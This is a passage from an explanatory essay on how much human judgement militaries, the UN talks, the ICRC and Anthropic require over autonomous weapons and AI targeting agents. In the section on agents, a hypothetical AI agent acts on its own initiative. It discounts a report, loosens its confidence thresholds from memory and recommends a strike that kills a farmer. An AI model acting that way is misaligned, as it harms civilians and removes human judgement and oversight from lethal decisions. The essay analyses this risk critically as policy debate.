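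Engineers can also make a weapon call off an attack when a set time runs out, when it loses track of its position or when it detects people near the target. They can test a timer thoroughly, but detecting people is much less certain, because the weapon will still attack if a roof or tree hides them from its camera.

### A ship and a town

Suppose one commander switches on a ship's gun to stop incoming missiles, and another sends a loitering weapon over a town to destroy rocket launchers. Neither will approve the individual attacks.

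| Limit | Ship's gun | Loitering weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Fast objects just above the water, heading for the ship | Rocket launchers |
| Area | Directions in which there are no other vessels | 4 km by 4 km, leaving out the hospital and schools |
| Duration | While the crew expect an attack | Two hours |
| Number of attacks | One for each incoming missile | Two |
| Halts if | The object climbs or turns away | The weapon detects people within 50 metres |

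The ship's commander can judge in advance nearly every attack these limits allow. Airliners do not fly just above the sea, so the height limit would have protected both the Brazilian airliner that Admiral Woodward spared and the Iranian one that the Vincennes shot down. A fishing boat moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers only 500 metres in the 90 seconds before a missile arrives. Between attacks, the crew can watch for boats and friendly aircraft and change the settings.

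At the UN talks in September 2026, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a system's operation (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, session transcript). The delegate said that in air defence, for example, nobody could usefully intervene within seconds. The ICRC's delegate said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

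The ship's commander can meet the ICRC's standard, but the commander over the town probably cannot. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. At two o'clock the commander can mark the hospital on the map, because it will not move, but at three a launcher may stop outside a bakery where 30 people are queuing. The launcher's crew may have surrendered, or friendly troops may have captured it. The weapon will still detect a launcher, and its camera cannot detect the queue because the people are under an awning.

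Before writing the limits on a weapon, a commander can look for changes in circumstances that would alter the decision to attack. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) provides invented battles for this purpose between two states, Alpha and Beta. Participants judge a basic scenario, then change its circumstances and judge it again. If adding a queue outside a bakery changes the commander's decision but not the weapon's behaviour, the limits are too loose.

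The commander could then have the weapon send a picture and wait for approval, or watch the street by drone and launch a missile that arrives within seconds. Either option brings the human judgement closer in time to the strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) observes that forces have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, often under supervision, but that these constraints are loosening.

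### Agents that interpret their orders

Setting limits in advance works only if the system keeps to the judgement people made when they set them. Davidovic argues that agents built on language models do not keep to it. In such an agent, a language model plans steps towards a goal, uses tools such as databases and drones, checks the results and tries again until it determines that the goal has been met. Davidovic is mainly concerned with agents that merge sensor data and manage a battle, which they often do long before anyone fires.

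She acknowledges there is no public evidence that Lattice relies on such agents. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". The Pentagon's innovation unit has also announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents both useful and dangerous. One is that they take initiative, so an agent that is unsure about a truck can send another drone instead of asking a person. Engineers can write a rule about when the agent must ask, but the language model may have to interpret that rule. Another is that they interpret orders and evidence. If an agent is told that a hostage may be on one of several trucks, it could pick the one where three cameras caught a little blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

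The agents break an order into sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes. An order to keep control of the air over one sector might become a list of surveillance and interception tasks that the agent rearranges when a new radar track appears. The agents also update their memory, so one that has stored how shade changed a vehicle's colour may accept a lower confidence level the next time.

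Suppose a commander tells an AI agent to protect a convoy from rockets. The agent decides to look for launchers along the northern road. It discounts a report of farm traffic because a similar report proved false last week, then recommends a strike on a truck, which kills the farmer driving it. The commander wanted the convoy to be safe, and the designers wanted an agent that planned well. Both intentions would have been the same if the agent had chosen a different truck, so neither explains why this farmer died. Investigators may also struggle to tell whether the agent made a mistake or had information they lacked, because its memory can lead it to treat two similar scenes differently.

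Such a strike would fail Davidovic's minimum test, because human judgement would no longer be a key part of its explanation or justification. She concludes that, for the foreseeable future, armies cannot justifiably use such agents to merge data or manage battles in lethal operations.

### Three objections to Davidovic

One objection is that people already exercise judgement when they develop and test the agent. Davidovic agrees that a person need not decide at every step, but replies that human judgement can become too remote from the outcome to serve its purposes, such as safety and responsibility.

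The comparison with mission command supports Davidovic's reply, even though human subordinates also interpret orders, set themselves sub-goals and remember past events. A general's order to hold a bridge does not explain why a platoon fired on a particular van, but the platoon leader's judgement does. If an agent replaces the platoon leader, the explanation no longer includes that human decision, which is a weakness in treating machines as subordinates. Her reply is less convincing for an agent whose designers have fixed its sub-goals and clear its memory before each mission, though such an agent would also lose much of its appeal.

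Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic answers that the agent makes too many decisions for anyone to follow, so only another AI system could supervise it. The human would then be judging whether the supervising system worked, not whether the truck was a launcher. She leaves open whether that could be enough. She is probably right that no one could follow the agent's reasoning in real time, but an officer can still check its conclusion against the original video.

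The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges the suspect, who is innocent. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, this happened mainly because of what the officer left out.

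This is a good reply when an officer sees only the agent's file. It is weaker when the officer has other sources, just as a prosecutor can ask for the footage. An officer who obtains a fresh drone pass, and would refuse the strike if it showed pipe, helps explain why the truck was hit. The agent still largely explains why the officer was looking at that truck and not another. The analogy also applies to human analysts who leave things out, but investigators can ask an analyst why.

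Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She recommends that armies stop relying on human approval where it has no real effect, test agents together with their users, and keep parts of the software free from interpretation by the language model. Limits on the area and number of attacks are obvious candidates for this protection, since ordinary code can block a weapon's release outside a boundary whatever the agent concludes. A rule against striking near civilians is harder to protect, because the agent may supply the count of civilians, so the rule would need a separate sensor. Such limits would make the agent safer but would not pass Davidovic's test, because they don't explain why the farmer inside the boundary died.

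### When advance control is active involvement

Active involvement means examining the case, which a person can sometimes do before it arises. For this to count, the commander must have considered the worst attack the weapon's limits allow and be willing to approve it. The facts behind that judgement must stay the same until impact, or the weapon must reliably detect any change and stop. The weapon must also be unable to loosen its own limits, and the commander must know how it fails and have the authority not to use it.

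The commander of the ship can meet these conditions, but the commander over the town cannot, because people move faster than the information about them. A commander who relies on an agent to decide what counts as a threat does not meet the conditions either. An officer who later examines each target with independent evidence is actively involved, but through that examination and not the original order.

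Santoro's designers are even further removed from the individual case. A minister who sets a threshold for every white van in a war has made a serious moral choice and should answer for it, but has not examined any van. The threshold is a policy on killing, which somebody still has to apply to each van.

A stretch of front line that civilians left months ago is an intermediate case between the ship and the town. A commander who has just searched it by drone could responsibly send a weapon to attack launchers there for 20 minutes, if nobody could reach the area in that time. The commander should also allow only one attack on each launcher, because nobody can judge before launch whether the crew will still be fighting after the first hit. Those who think dignity requires someone to consider each person killed would still object, because the commander has judged the crews only as a group.

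## What states, armed forces and AI companies require of the human

Few of the rules that governments and companies have written for AI in war set a standard for how carefully a person must judge. Most accept both the judgement of a commander who sends a weapon over an empty stretch of front for 20 minutes and that of an officer who studies one truck for half an hour.

### The American directive

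The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected.

The directive does not require anyone to approve each attack. The US government said in 2018 that the appropriate level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the kind of fighting. On this reading, people exercise judgement when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and determine that its use will be lawful. The ship's gun meets that standard easily. The loitering weapon over the town might meet it too, if a trained commander judged before launch that using it would be lawful.

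The directive sets stricter requirements for the weapon itself, which must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator. Operators need training in the weapon's limitations and a screen they can easily understand. If machine learning changes how the weapon behaves, testers must examine it again. Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need.

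These duties apply to weapons. Software that only recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so Maven appears to fall outside the directive. A program that ranks 1,000 targets for people to approve may therefore face lighter rules than a drone that picks one target by itself.

The rules for buying software do not reliably fill this gap. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an invented AI programme and a conventional software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They found that the controls for human oversight were spread across supplementary documents instead of built into the plans and reviews that a programme must complete. For example, an office buying software to recognise trucks must write a test strategy and a cybersecurity strategy, but whether it also tests that an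 officer can check a label against the original video depends largely on how it interprets the supplementary guidance.

Lugo and Davis studied documents, not real purchases, so a careful office may well run such tests in practice. They recommend a separate track for AI within the same route, with changes to the planning documents.

### From starting attacks to monitoring them

The US armed forces have a separate targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without a public announcement. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It also describes a future shift to systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

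Such a change would make active involvement passive. If one officer monitors 20 weapons and each starts an attack every ten minutes, the officer has an average of 30 seconds to judge each attack.

The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

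Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official did not explain which decisions are critical. The statement is compatible with the doctrine, whose chapter on autonomy is about the future, and with the Phalanx gun, which selects and fires at targets without AI.

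### An update with no published result

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a review of the directive every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It must tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so they may know more than the public.

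The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. A system whose supervisor has a stop button could meet that definition even if the supervisor approves none of its attacks.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that month about the risks of hastily revising the existing directive. Gallego (2026) credits the directive with ensuring that weapons work as expected and stay within a set area, and that people can stop them. He asks how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

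The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. A new command for unmanned and autonomous forces is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The order of two words at the UN

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible further instrument.

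The group's 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" lets the form of control vary, so a ship's crew might set limits on a gun beforehand, while an officer might examine a farmhouse just before a strike. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states that year whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control before a weapon selected its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. He later moved the phrase from the section on existing law to one on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move made the phrase look more like a new duty.

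The text that the expert group agreed in September 2026 calls for "control and human judgment", replacing "human judgment and control". Delegates argued at length over the change, according to a United Nations transcript. Israel's delegate said the earlier order made it easy to read the text as a demand for ongoing human control of the weapon. Britain's delegate supported the new order because armed forces also exercise control through governance and technical limits, which a focus on one moment of human responsibility could miss.

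Pakistan's delegate objected that "control" without "human" before it might suggest that a machine could control itself. The delegate also wanted judgement to come before control, because people must judge what the law requires before they can use controls to carry it out. Norway reluctantly accepted the new order but resisted wording that could make a decision before launch sufficient in every case. The law requires constant care to spare civilians, which can mean judging again when circumstances change.

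Pakistan's delegate also distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. The commander over the town could satisfy a rule that demands only care by being very careful before launch, even if the weapon had no radio link and nobody could act when people gathered outside the bakery.

### What the agreed text requires

The text covers only autonomous weapons. In den Bosch explained on the last day that a weapon's capability matters, whatever its designers intended. A weapon set to look for any launcher in a district is covered because it selects which objects to attack. A missile that attacks a particular formation an officer has identified is apparently not covered. Software like Maven or Lavender is also not covered when it only recommends targets.

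The July draft listed ways to put human judgement and control into practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), these included the kinds of limit found in the December 2025 version, as well as oversight by a responsible chain of command so that a person can assess whether the weapon's use is lawful. The ICRC's delegate called these measures a minimum and pointed out that they set no maximum area or duration. Israel's delegate regarded them as practical tools that states could use where appropriate.

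In den Bosch later said that the final report included measures of this kind and a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. The ICRC had called predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

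The chair had already removed a paragraph telling states not to make or acquire weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to a United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told the meeting that the phrase did not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposed using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

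This is a fair reading, since the group had no mandate to write law. Accepting it also concedes less to opponents of human control than it may seem to, because the ICRC too bases its demand for control over a weapon's effects on existing law. The two disagree about how much that law requires, and the agreed text does not settle the question.

### What the Red Cross wants, and why others resist

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than existing law. It would ban autonomous weapons designed or used so that a person's presence triggers them, or whose target profile represents people, and let the rest target only objects that are military by nature. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because a machine might attack someone who is wounded or surrendering. It adds that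 police forces or armed groups could acquire these weapons.

Under these rules, a person would have to choose every human target, so an autonomous drone could not hunt individual fighters. This would only partly meet Heyns's and Asaro's demand that a human being consider each person killed, because a weapon could still attack a rocket launcher with three people in the cab. The rules also would not protect the men on a list like Lavender's if an officer approved each name.

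Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough (bdnews24, 2026). At a meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. The delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own forms of control.

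Existing law applies, and a new rule that only said so would be pointless. But the law does not set the size of an "attack" or the longest time a weapon may search for a target. If each state decides these points for itself, one may let a weapon search for 20 minutes and another for a week, and both will call it human control. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that many different national interpretations could undermine the law. In den Bosch has also reported that some countries see a gap in accountability because the law places duties on people and states, not on machines.

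### Two more years

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on new rules. Instead, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

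About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains. The advantage of consensus is that a treaty would have the consent of the countries that build most of these weapons, but it also lets those countries keep the treaty weak.

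### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies can set their own conditions. Anthropic's software runs on the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in the Iran war. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over the limits of that use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force.

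The Pentagon says publicly that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The two sides therefore describe current practice in similar terms. It is harder to settle whether a supplier may set a limit that the government could otherwise change.

The June memorandum does not name any company. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Bloomberg's report later that month still described Anthropic as a supplier to the classified networks.

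The government has a good argument about authority, because voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither can hold a company's chief executive to account for how a war is fought. A supplier that switched off its software during a battle could also get soldiers killed. Anthropic's argument is that the people who build a model often know best how it fails. A maker who warns that a product is unfit for a certain use is doing what the tracing condition requires of designers. The two arguments are partly compatible, because a company can refuse to sell software for uses it considers unsafe without having the power to switch it off mid-battle.

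Anthropic's conditions also give only limited protection to the people targeted. The company objects to autonomous weapons because the models are not reliable enough, so the objection will lapse if they become so. A human still makes the final decision even if an officer spends 20 seconds on each name. And a ban on "fully autonomous weapons" depends on a definition, which Tan points out people cannot agree on.

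### Which conditions the rules secure

An officer needs time, outside information, knowledge of how the software fails, legal competence, freedom to refuse, a default of not striking, and an obligation to give reasons. The table lists what each rule or proposal requires of a person and which of these conditions it helps to secure.

| Rule or proposal | What a person must do | Conditions it helps to secure | Status |
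|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon | Knowledge of its limits; a partial default of not striking, since it must stop or ask if it cannot keep to them | Pentagon policy; update ordered |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Initiate actions now, perhaps only monitor them later | None firmly, though it warns against over-reliance | Military guidance |
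| UN expert text, September 2026 | Exercise control and judgement so that the weapon's use is lawful | Some knowledge of the weapon's effects | Not binding |
| ICRC proposals | Choose every human target | Knowledge of the weapon's effects | Proposed treaty rules |
| Anthropic's position | Make the final decision to use force | Freedom to refuse, at least formally | In dispute with the Pentagon |

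None of the published requirements sets a minimum time for examining a target, which is the most obvious omission. They also don't require officers to seek evidence from outside the system or give written reasons, and they don't protect the careers of officers who refuse. The directive and the UN text mainly cover weapons that choose their own targets, but much of the killing described in Gaza and Iran began with lists that people approved.

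The most relevant requirement for those lists is the much older duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It applies whether a person, a program or an old database proposed the target. It would give an officer a legal reason to ask for a new image of a building before approving a strike, but it sets no minimum time for the officer's review, and a superior in a hurry can always claim that more time was not feasible.
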